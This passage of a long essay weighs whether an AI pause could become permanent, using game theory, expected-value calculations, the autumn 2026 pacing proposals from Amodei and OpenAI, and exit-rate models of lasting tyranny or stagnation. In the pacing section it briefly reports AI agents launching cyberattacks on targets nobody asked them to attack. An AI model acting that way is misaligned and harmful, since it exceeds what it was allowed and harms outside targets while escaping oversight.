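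People remembered nuclear power, though, and the United States still started very few new reactors for decades. People who want a technology may not be able to overcome those who benefit from restricting it. Grace's argument is stronger for AI because a pause on the most advanced models would leave a large industry in place. The post *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* describes a pause that applies only to the few companies with huge numbers of chips, while existing AI systems remain in use. Those companies would have money, skilled staff and millions of customers who wanted something better. American reactor builders had much less support by the time their industry had shrunk.

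*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from 30 November, argues the opposite. The "jump" is building superintelligence, and wolajacy thinks never building it would be worse than a moderate existential risk. According to the post, only two things fundamentally drive AI progress: steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, debt prices and market sentiment, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding. Investors who left would be difficult to win back.

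This is a plausible reason to expect a slow restart, but only weak support for expecting no restart at all. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. Under the post's assumptions, chips would keep improving, so each year a smaller investment would buy the same computing power. Eventually a company or government could afford to restart the work without a boom.

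A company can also plan its restart before it stops. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading AI company stop its research on new capabilities and resume training if its rivals do not follow. The company would move staff to safety work and products instead of firing them, which would avoid the loss of skills that made restarting reactor construction so expensive. The weakness is that the company would have to judge whether rivals were really responding, and Irving admits that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. If every rival did pause, the companies would still need another rule for starting again.

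### Agreeing to stop without agreeing how to start

Carlsmith calls stopping AI development "red-lighting" and approving the next step once it is safe enough "green-lighting." Rules for green-lighting are hardest to write for countries that distrust each other. Inside one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that keeps them secret from competitors, but no such neutral regulator exists for the United States and China.

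If American developers wanted to build a more powerful model under an international agreement, they would have to explain to inspectors why it was safe, and the explanation might reveal their best algorithms. If some of the inspectors were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, American officials would assume that the algorithms would leak. A leak would also help any secret project, which would shorten the time the pause could work. The Chinese government would have the same problem with American inspectors.

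Both governments could therefore want to restart and still fail to agree on how. A pause could then last a very long time even if nobody hated technology or wanted a permanent ban. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted inspection or more neutral evaluators might help. He also mentions sharing the secrets openly, though he thinks national security officials would find that very hard to accept. He prefers standards that continue to apply at each new level of capability to a single pause followed by unrestricted development.

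A country that grew tired of waiting could leave the agreement, but Carlsmith argues that it might have good reason to stay. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, compared with 60% if its rival builds it first and 10% if both go slowly. It would therefore want to go slowly as long as its rival did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

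A country's incentive to stay in a pause would weaken as AI became safer. Suppose it values a future it dominates at 1 and a shared one at 0.75. With Carlsmith's risks of 10% for going slowly together and 50% for rushing ahead alone, going slowly is worth 0.675 (0.9 × 0.75) and rushing is worth 0.5. Now suppose safety research cuts the risk of rushing to 20%. Rushing is then worth 0.8, more than even a risk-free shared future.

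A pause that achieved its purpose could thus become harder to maintain. This supports Grace's view that development would restart, but it might restart as a race to dominate the world, which many longtermists wanted the pause to prevent.

### How much delay is worth having

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom gave longtermists an argument for patience by calculating that, for a utilitarian who counts all future people equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), he asks instead what would be best for people already alive. They have a reason to hurry, because safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives and some of them die every day before it arrives.

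From that perspective, Bostrom finds, according to Carlsmith, that even a perfectly managed pause should usually be short. It might last a few years at most, starting once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safe. This holds even if superintelligence would initially be 99% likely to kill everyone, because the case for waiting depends mainly on how fast the risk falls. Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban without a formal decision.

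Carlsmith objects that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. He uses rough figures to compare the two perspectives. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he takes the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI to be about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on the perspective. He thinks this would be easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

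The longest acceptable delay depends heavily on perspective. Suppose waiting eventually cuts the risk from AI from 20% to 10%. For people alive today, with a yearly death rate of 0.75%, that improvement is worth a delay of up to about 16 years. If the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk to civilisation, the limit is about 118 years. Both figures assume that development eventually restarts.

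### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much that possibility matters. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not forecasts. Let a successful transition to advanced AI be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% now, going ahead is worth 0.8. Waiting would cut the risk to 10%, but there is some chance, p, that the pause never ends and leaves a frozen world worth v. Waiting is then worth

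(1 − p) × 0.9 + p × v

If a frozen world is as bad as a catastrophe (v = 0), waiting is better only when p, the chance that the pause is permanent, is below about 11%. If a frozen world is worth half as much as success, waiting is better when p is below 25%. If it is worth more than 0.8 times as much as success, waiting is better even if the pause is certain to be permanent.

The highest acceptable chance of a permanent pause also depends on how much safety the waiting buys:

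| Risk of catastrophe after waiting (20% before) | Frozen world worth 0 | Frozen world worth 0.5 | Frozen world worth 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | 33% | 75% |
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| 15% | 6% | 14% | 50% |
| 18% | 2% | 6% | 29% |

Matthew Barnett's 10% to 50% can't simply replace p, because it includes pauses that end after a few decades and isn't conditional on anyone starting a pause. Suppose instead that half of all pauses lost their end date and one in five of those never ended. The chance of a permanent pause would then be 10%, which is just low enough to justify waiting in the worst case in the table's second row.

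People disagree most about how good the world would be if a pause never ended. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, because a pause would hold back most other technologies too. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes an even more pessimistic view of a future without AI, from the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that within 100 years humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help.

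*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* considers Alexander's second figure far too high and expects medicine, fusion, space travel and living standards to keep improving without AGI. A longtermist might still value that future at close to 0, because a pleasant few thousand years on Earth would be a tiny part of what civilisation could have achieved. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might value it much closer to 1. So in this calculation, a longtermist may have more reason than an ordinary voter to fear a permanent pause.

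The calculation leaves out the harm from delay. If civilisation faced a 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe, a successful 50-year pause would lower the worst-case threshold from about 11% to about 6.5%. It also leaves out the chance that a pause fails because a less careful developer keeps going, or that the system enforcing it becomes a dictatorship. But the calculation could also understate the case for a pause, because it counts every transition without a catastrophe as a complete success. In some of these transitions, a small group would use obedient AI to take permanent control, and a pause might give other people time to prevent that.

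The calculation also treats the length of the pause as random, but a pause would be more likely to last if AI stayed dangerous. If researchers never learned to control superintelligence, never restarting might be the right decision, and comparing that outcome with success would be misleading because success was never possible.

Governments could also lower p by designing the pause well. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues for a pause even if the risk of ruin is only 5%. It accepts that restarting might be politically difficult, but says the fair comparison is with the best pause people could realistically get, not with one that makes no attempt to limit its side effects.

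### A chance to pause that may not last

Peter Barnett, not to be confused with Matthew Barnett, argues in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) that if governments wait to decide on a pause, they could lose the ability to restrain AI. Powerful chips may spread too widely to track. Better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power. Someone might also release a catastrophically dangerous model, which others could then copy.

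He thinks it may be impossible to know when the world will pass this "point of no return", so he recommends acting early. His proposals are meant to keep a future pause possible with fairly small sacrifices today, and they don't require governments to impose a pause now. Carlsmith similarly calls for "building the brakes".

The two Barnetts start from many of the same facts. Because computing is getting cheaper and algorithms are improving, Matthew expects that a long pause would need a police state, and Peter wants controls in place before the technology spreads. Both could be right. But the faster the technology spreads, the less likely an ordinary pause is to last forever, because somebody would break it. A permanent pause becomes likely only if controls on hardware keep working for a very long time or a very powerful authority replaces them.

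Losing the ability to pause would also be harder to reverse than most laws, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A parliament can repeal a restriction, though it may not want to for decades. This is a good reason to preserve the option of pausing. An accelerationist could answer that a government able to pause AI will be tempted to do so, and that the chip tracking that makes a short pause possible would also make a long one easier.

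Supporters of a pause disagree about when it should start. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* lists common reasons for waiting. A later pause would give safety researchers more advanced AI to work with. The public may tolerate only a few months of pausing, which it would be foolish to waste. And if people paused now and nothing terrible seemed likely, they might turn against safety measures altogether. The post calls these reasons questionable, but they matter for how a pause would end, since better models to study might help researchers show that the next ones are safe. But if Peter Barnett is right, a later pause would also be harder to enforce.

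### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

The heads of two leading AI companies proposed slower development instead of a halt. Amodei published the first plan in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that even an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if developers use the time for safety research.

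His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

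*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models.

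OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. A week earlier, their colleague Jakub Pachocki had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity could help show when a model had reached a limit, but not whether the safeguards worked, so companies would need a separate test to decide when to move to the next limit.

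These plans mostly use conditions where a temporary law would use an end date:

| Proposal | End date | Review | Condition for continuing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, September | None in the three steps | Outside evaluators check companies' practices | Companies take enough time to make models safe, and evaluators confirm it |
| Amodei, November | None in the five principles | Audits and embedded evaluators | Models meet the testing and risk rules, and development stays within the speed limit |
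| Altman and Brockman, November | Limits that change over time instead of a date | Implied, because the limits would change | Companies show adequate safeguards before each new threshold |
| Irving, November | Depends on how rivals respond | The company judges whether rivals are pausing | Training resumes if the pause does not lead others to pause |

The missing end dates are less worrying because Germany's nuclear moratorium had one and became permanent anyway. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless someone renews it, along with transparency and several independent oversight bodies. A sunset clause would be more useful alongside a safety standard that companies could meet.

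The reviews in Amodei's plan apply to the companies, and evaluators who check whether a company is obeying a limit may not be well placed to judge whether the limit is still needed. If the speed limit became law, someone would need to be responsible for considering whether to loosen it. Amodei's plan also relies on his confidence that safe AI is achievable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If safe AI is not achievable, honest evaluators might never approve the next step, and pacing would become the pause that Amodei rejects.

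The OpenAI proposal comes closer to accepting a permanent limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They expect the limits to loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities improve. But they also argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Lifting the last limits might therefore require people to become much more capable, in addition to better alignment.

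An accelerationist could fairly call that a possible permanent cap, but it would be much narrower than a halt to technological progress. AI somewhat more capable than people could still cure diseases and design machines. Any company could abandon a voluntary limit, but the cap would be much harder to escape if every government made it law and gave one body the power to enforce it.

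## How long "permanent" would have to last

A cap on AI or a world dictatorship is permanent only to the extent that people fail to leave it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean at least millions of years, while accelerationists rarely give a figure. We can compare the two using exit rates, the chance that a state of the world ends in a given year. At a constant exit rate of 1%, a state lasts 100 years on average and has only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 years (0.99^1000). To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an exit rate of about 0.00007% a year, or one in 1.4 million.

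Historians could never establish a rate that low from the historical record. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something fails to happen in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Historians would therefore need more than four million country-years without a single exit, and 200 countries over 5,000 years would give them only one million. Any case for such stability has to rest on arguments about how it would work.

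Nobody knows the exit rate of a regime that doesn't exist yet, and averaging the possible rates understates its chance of lasting a very long time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI-run dictatorship would have an exit rate of 1% a year, and a 10% chance that the rate would be one in ten million a year. Its chance of lasting a million years is then about 9%, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Using the average rate, about 0.9% a year, would put that chance near zero.

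Tarsney (2022) points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that an uncertain constant rate behaves like a falling one, because survival is evidence that the rate was low all along. If the dictatorship in the example had already lasted 500 years, the chance that it was the durable kind would have risen from 10% to about 94%. Someone who thinks most tyrannies would collapse within a few centuries can still worry about permanent tyranny if they think there is a real chance of the durable kind.

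### Will society settle down eventually?

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that society will probably end up in some stable state, starting from the assumption that there is a fixed chance of entering one each year. If that chance is 0.1%, society has a 63% chance of having entered such a state after 1,000 years and a 99% chance after 5,000.

This assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall over time. If it started at 0.5% and halved every century, society would have about a 37% chance of never settling. Finnveden and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that if several stable states look fairly likely today and later become permanently very unlikely, something about society must already have stabilised to rule them out.

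The argument also assumes that society stays in a stable state once it enters one. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a stable state and a 0.01% chance each year of leaving it, it would spend about 91% of its time in stable states. But each would last 10,000 years on average, and society would pass through about 90 of them in a million years, so which one came first would hardly matter by the end.

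The argument also does not imply that the final state will be bad. If each year brings a 0.01% chance of permanent tyranny, a 0.02% chance of permanent stagnation and a 0.07% chance of a secure, open society, the eventual chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. People can improve these chances only by changing one rate relative to the others. A pause on AI that reduced all three rates by the same proportion would delay the outcome without changing the eventual chances.

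### Lock-in escape velocity

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a world government that uses ten secure years to arrange 20 more, and then 40. It starts with a fairly high exit rate and lowers it over time, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose each stage is longer than the last, and a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each one. Its chance of surviving 20 stages, or about 10 million years, is about 12%. If the stages did not get longer, and the regime faced a 10% risk of ending every ten years, its chance of lasting even 1,270 years would be about one in 650,000.

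With 90% success at every stage, the regime still falls eventually. To have any chance of lasting forever, its failure chance has to shrink quickly enough from one stage to the next:

| Chance of failure at each stage | Chance of lasting 1,270 years | Chance of lasting 10 million years | Chance of lasting forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every ten years, with no lengthening | 0.0002% | Practically zero | Zero |
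| 10% at every stage, with stages doubling in length | 48% | 12% | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with stages doubling | 77% | 69% | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, with stages doubling | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The third row shows that a regime that is certain to fall eventually can still have a good chance of outlasting anything in human history. For most purposes, then, MacAskill's argument requires each stage to last about twice as long as the one before. Odds that improve from one stage to the next would strengthen the argument but aren't necessary.

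But doubling a stage's length without increasing the risk means halving the yearly exit rate, and this gets harder to verify. By the tenth stage, which lasts 5,120 years, the rate would have to be about 0.002%. Leaders can learn from experience to prevent coups that threaten a government every decade or so, but they will probably have no experience of a once-in-50,000-years danger before it arrives, and they may not survive it.

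Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give some reasons to think that a regime could become more stable gradually. It can spread the work over time, learn to design more stable AI as it goes, and decide later which values to make permanent. Some of that work, such as building a system for vetting important AI systems, might also make further stability easy to achieve. They concede that other factors could make each further gain harder.

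MacAskill expects leaders to keep trying, because power is useful for promoting almost any values and giving it up might let a fascist take it. He lists many rulers who tried to entrench an ideology, with mixed results. Some found it easier to destroy a rival belief for good than to keep their own in power. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. But the Catholic Church lost its dominance over western Christianity in the Reformation less than two centuries later. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass within a year of Mary's death.

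### How long states and regimes have lasted

A regime that reaches escape velocity gets safer as it ages, but premodern states seem to have become more vulnerable at first. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis, a method researchers often use to study deaths, to the lifespans of states. They examined 324 states from five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. In humans, by comparison, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years.

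The early rise is not certain. Resilience reports that Scheffer's team found similar results in a second database, but that an earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age on an empire's risk of falling. Neither pattern supports MacAskill's argument, because exit rates would have to keep falling for a regime to last millions of years. If the risk levelled off at 0.5% a year, a 200-year-old state would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another 1,000 years.

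Modern regimes change even faster. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a regime as the formal and informal rules for choosing leaders. Its data include more than 2,000 regimes in 197 countries and other political units since 1789. Even if all of those units had existed for the whole period, the average regime would have lasted only about 22 years.

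The rate depends heavily on what counts as an exit. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and reports that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. If 5% of autocratic regimes fell each year and half of them gave way to another autocracy, a regime would last 20 years on average, but a country would stay autocratic for 40. Similarly, Washington State University reports that Chinese dynasties lasted no more than about 300 years, yet China had emperors, with some interruptions, from 221 BC until 1912. The shorter spans are relevant to fears of a particular dictator, and the longer ones to fears of dictatorship in general.

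In comments published by the University of Exeter, the researchers also say that some past societies came through crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". A state that reinvents itself survives while its values change, so even the oldest states in the data may be poor evidence for value lock-in.

The closest real example of bootstrapping may be an autocrat who holds elections. *Autocratic Elections* argues that elections make a regime more likely to fall around the time of the vote, but can help it survive in the long run by making it better at repressing opponents and winning over potential rivals. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held regular elections and ruled for 71 years, until it lost one in 2000.

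### Does AGI make this evidence irrelevant?

Finnveden and his co-authors think the instability of past regimes is weak evidence about a world with AGI, because many causes of that instability would disappear. Foreign armies ended both Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century. A world government could not fall this way because there would be no foreign armies.

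This is a good reason not to apply old exit rates directly to an AI-run regime. But removing the main causes of collapse is not enough to make a regime last a million years. Suppose a typical state has a 1% annual exit rate, made up of 0.5% from foreign attack, 0.3% from coups and revolts, 0.15% from succession, and 0.05% from everything else. If AGI eliminated the first three, the state would last 2,000 years on average instead of 100. An even chance of lasting a million years would require eliminating about 99.993% of the original risk, including almost all of the 0.05% whose causes nobody has identified.

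The rulers themselves might still end a regime. Djuve and her co-authors found that regimes most commonly ended through coups and transformations guided by the people in charge. Loyal AI would help prevent a coup, but it would also help the rulers change the system if they decided to. To rule out such a change, rulers would have to bind their future selves as well as their subjects, for instance by giving control to AI systems that would refuse later orders. Few rulers in the past had any means of doing this, so we can't learn from history how many would want to.

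Scheffer takes the opposite view. He says we can't expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised states for millennia, such as discontent over unfairness and scarcity. He is probably right about present-day governments, but he was not writing about a regime with an army of loyal robots, which might survive any amount of discontent.

The record of past regimes is more relevant to stagnation than to value lock-in. A government that banned AGI before anyone built it would have to enforce the ban with human police, soldiers and officials, all of whom can retire, defect or change their minds, so its exit rate might be much closer to those of past regimes. A government could avoid depending on people by building AGI for itself and denying it to everyone else, but then it would be the kind of regime longtermists fear most.

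### Why long-run effects might wash out

Even a permanent tyranny would not make today's choices matter for millions of years unless the alternative to it also lasted that long. Suppose tyranny is permanent, but a free society has a 0.01% chance each year of becoming a tyranny. Preventing a tyranny today would then gain 10,000 years of freedom on average before tyranny came anyway. That would be a great achievement, but its benefits would last far less than a million years.

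Tarsney built a model to show how much this matters. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would add 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. His assumptions about the second option are deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour for 1,000 years to surviving that millennium, its chance of survival would rise by only one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that effort. On these assumptions, the $1 million raises humanity's chance of survival by two in 100 trillion.

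The benefit then lasts until what Tarsney calls an "exogenous nullifying event". A later extinction would cancel the benefit of having survived. If humanity had died out, the rise of another intelligent species could cancel some or all of the loss. Either way, the earlier success or failure stops making a difference. If these events happen at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). When civilisation stays on Earth and creates the same value every year, the expected value of the spending is

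p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × v ÷ r

where p is the improvement in the chance of survival and v is the value civilisation creates each year. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion healthy years of life, so p × v is about 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts. At that pace it takes about 83 million years to match the 10,000 from public health. The spending on extinction is better only if nullifying events come less than about once in 83 million years.

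Things look very different if people settle other stars, because the value at stake grows as civilisation spreads. Tarsney assumes that settlement begins in 1,000 years, expands at a tenth of the speed of light and supports an average of 300 million people per star. The spending on extinction then wins if nullifying events come less than about once in 7,400 years. The table shows its value as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes:

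| Average time between nullifying events | If civilisation stays on Earth | If it settles other stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

These thresholds depend on guesses. If $1 million improved the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and Earth one day supported 100 times as much value as now, spending to prevent extinction would still be the better choice even if civilisation stayed on Earth and faced a nullifying event about every 170 years.

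Tarsney also considers uncertainty about the assumptions. If there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that civilisation will settle space, and then a one-in-1,000 chance that nullifying events will be as rare as one in a million years, spending to prevent extinction is still worth about 47 times as much as spending on public health. Nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, and Tarsney is uneasy about basing decisions on such small probabilities. He suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions or trillions.

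His model is about extinction, but he thinks it is discouraging for people who want to improve institutions or values. A reform is relatively easy to undo, and someone else may achieve it later if it fails now, so its effects are likely to fade sooner than those of preventing extinction. An institution run by AGI could change this conclusion, since its purpose would be to make reforms very hard to undo.

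MacAskill argues that extinction is less final than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth died, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than people assume. The same reasoning applies to human tyrannies, because aliens might eventually replace them too.

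### Aliens and the sun

Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever just isn't at issue here", because even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with "grabby" aliens in roughly a billion years. "Grabby" is his term for civilisations that expand quickly through space.

The date of any contact with aliens is very uncertain. Tarsney cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg and colleagues in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Finnveden and his co-authors also consider alien civilisations the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable society, but a lock-in would still meet their definition if aliens ended it after a billion years.

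Hanson's limit makes little difference to the argument, though he is right that "forever" is the wrong word. A billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. If nullifying events happened about once in a billion years in Tarsney's model, the spending to prevent extinction would still be worth nearly five times as much as spending on public health for an Earthbound civilisation, and vastly more for one that settled other stars.

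If a society stopped inventing before it could leave Earth, the brightening sun would probably end its stagnation before aliens did. Tarsney notes that the sun could make Earth uninhabitable in about 500 million years. If aliens did arrive sooner, they would end the stagnation much as American warships ended Japan's in 1853, but the aliens' technology could be millions of years ahead, and they might not want to trade.

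### What each camp needs

The two camps need very different exit rates, because they care about different lengths of time:

| Time that matters | Who might care about it | Exit rate that gives an even chance of lasting that long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | A patient waiting for a cure | 6.7% a year |
| 50 years | A 30-year-old who hopes AI will extend their life | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | Caplan, in his estimate for world totalitarianism | 0.07% |
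| 1 million years | Longtermists concerned with global value lock-in | 0.00007% |

For an accelerationist who counts only people alive today, a halt that lasts for decades might as well be permanent. If a worldwide halt to AI had a 1% chance of ending each year, there would be about a 61% chance that it was still in force 50 years later, when someone who is 30 today would be 80 or dead. Exit rates of around 1% a year are common in history, and some national bans on technology have lasted that long. For the million years that concern longtermists, the exit rate would have to be about 20,000 times lower than for 50 years.

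This makes the accelerationist's claim about duration much more plausible, although somebody would still have to impose the halt on every country. It also limits what the claim can justify. If development restarts after 50 years, the people who died waiting have lost everything they hoped for, but nearly all of humanity's possible future remains. A longtermist could reasonably accept that loss for even a small reduction in the risk of permanent tyranny, though it would also be reasonable for someone who counts only present lives to refuse.

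Accelerationists who want intelligence to spread to the stars can't rely on this easier standard. A 200-year halt would delay Jezos and bayeslord's vision by 200 years. To show that regulation threatens to prevent the vision rather than delay it, these accelerationists would need either an exit rate as low as the one longtermists need or a reason to think that a stagnant society would destroy itself before it could recover.

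Longtermists can also retreat to the weaker claim that a long but temporary tyranny would be worth preventing. A tyranny that ruled ten billion people for 1,000 years would govern about 125 billion lives of 80 years each, slightly more than the roughly 117 billion people that demographers estimate have ever been born. That would be a strong reason to prevent it, but other problems also affect billions of people, and a longtermist who accepted the shorter timescale could no longer argue that the risk of lock-in outweighs almost all of them.

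## Who accepts that this century decides

Both camps are divided over the irreversibility premise, which holds that society could enter a state with almost no way out this century and that choices made now decide which state that is. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls the lock-in part of his own case "pretty hand-wavy" but thinks the rest holds without it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that technology will take roughly the same course whatever people choose.

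Others are sceptical of both camps. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in posts on Crooked Timber, doubts that values are unusually easy to shape today and will soon harden. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to change too slowly for AI to remake society all at once.

| Who | Is a state with almost no way out possible? | Could society enter it this century? | Do choices made now decide which one? |
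| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacAskill in 2020 | He doesn't rule it out | Unlikely | Later generations will probably have more influence |
| MacAskill in 2025 | Yes | Fairly likely | Yes, to a large extent |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Yes | Yes, if AGI arrives in time | They leave this open |
| Karnofsky | Plausibly | A serious possibility | Yes, and this century matters even without lock-in |
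| Longtermists who put extinction first | Extinction is; fixed values are doubtful | Yes, through extinction | They decide whether humanity survives, but little else that lasts |
| Jezos and bayeslord | Not while more adaptive rivals exist | They warn of stasis but give no date | They help or hinder a natural process |
| Andreessen | No, because societies grow or die | No | They decide how fast progress comes |
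| Thiel | Apparently, under a one-world state | Yes | Yes |
| Barnett and colleagues | A permanent ban on AI is not | No | They decide only the timing |
| Schliesser | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Their argument is about pace | They expect slower change | Yes, through reform of institutions |

Several of these entries are interpretations, because hardly anyone outside longtermism addresses the three claims directly.

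### The hinge of history

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, had the impression that many longtermists he knew would give the claim that we live at such a time more than a 30% chance of being true. He found this striking, because people can care about the far future without thinking the present is special.

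MacAskill (2020) developed his doubts the next year in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He measures a period's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given sum then rather than investing it. He defines the hinge claim as the view that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come, which is few if humanity settles other stars. If nothing else set us apart, the chance that any one of us is among the million most influential would be one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it's false. A medical trial with a barely significant result provides a factor of about three, so reaching ten million would take roughly 15 such trials, all independent. MacAskill points out that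 the case for an approaching lock-in consists of informal arguments.

He also thinks the conclusion should make people suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People pay most attention to the events around them, and those who want action on existential risk have a motive to think that the moment is critical. One of his examples is Li Si, who told the king of Qin more than 2,200 years ago that his chance to unite China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin united China in 221 BC, and its dynasty fell about 15 years later. But China had emperors for most of the next two millennia, so Li Si was partly right.

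MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. We would rather that person had left money to us than spent it on doing good as they understood it, and future people may feel the same way about us.

The practical conclusion is that longtermists should mostly save. At 5% a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly, the investment becomes about seven times as large relative to the economy. However, a modest risk of lock-in, such as a 1% chance each year that someone takes permanent control and makes the savings useless, would cancel this gain. Only about 13% of such plans would survive for 200 years, so the expected share of the economy would be slightly smaller than at the start (0.13 × 7 ≈ 0.9).

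The argument from numbers is also weaker than it looks, because it starts by treating us as random members of all humanity, and we know we are unusual. We live on a single planet, in a small civilisation, during a burst of growth that can't last. MacAskill calculates that if the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be ten billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He accepts that such facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years.

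If the hinge were equally likely to fall in any of the next 30 centuries, the chance that it falls in this one would be about 3%. Raising that to 30% would take evidence about 12 times more likely if this is the hinge century than if it isn't. That is a demanding standard for informal arguments, but far easier to meet than a factor of ten million. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, also criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

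MacAskill distinguishes being influential from living at a pivotal time. If a prehistoric hunter's decisions shaped all later history but no one could have known they would, the hunter lived at a pivotal time but was not influential in MacAskill's sense. The irreversibility premise requires only that we live at a pivotal time, but people who want to act on it also need some idea of which choices matter and in which direction.

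### MacAskill's change of mind

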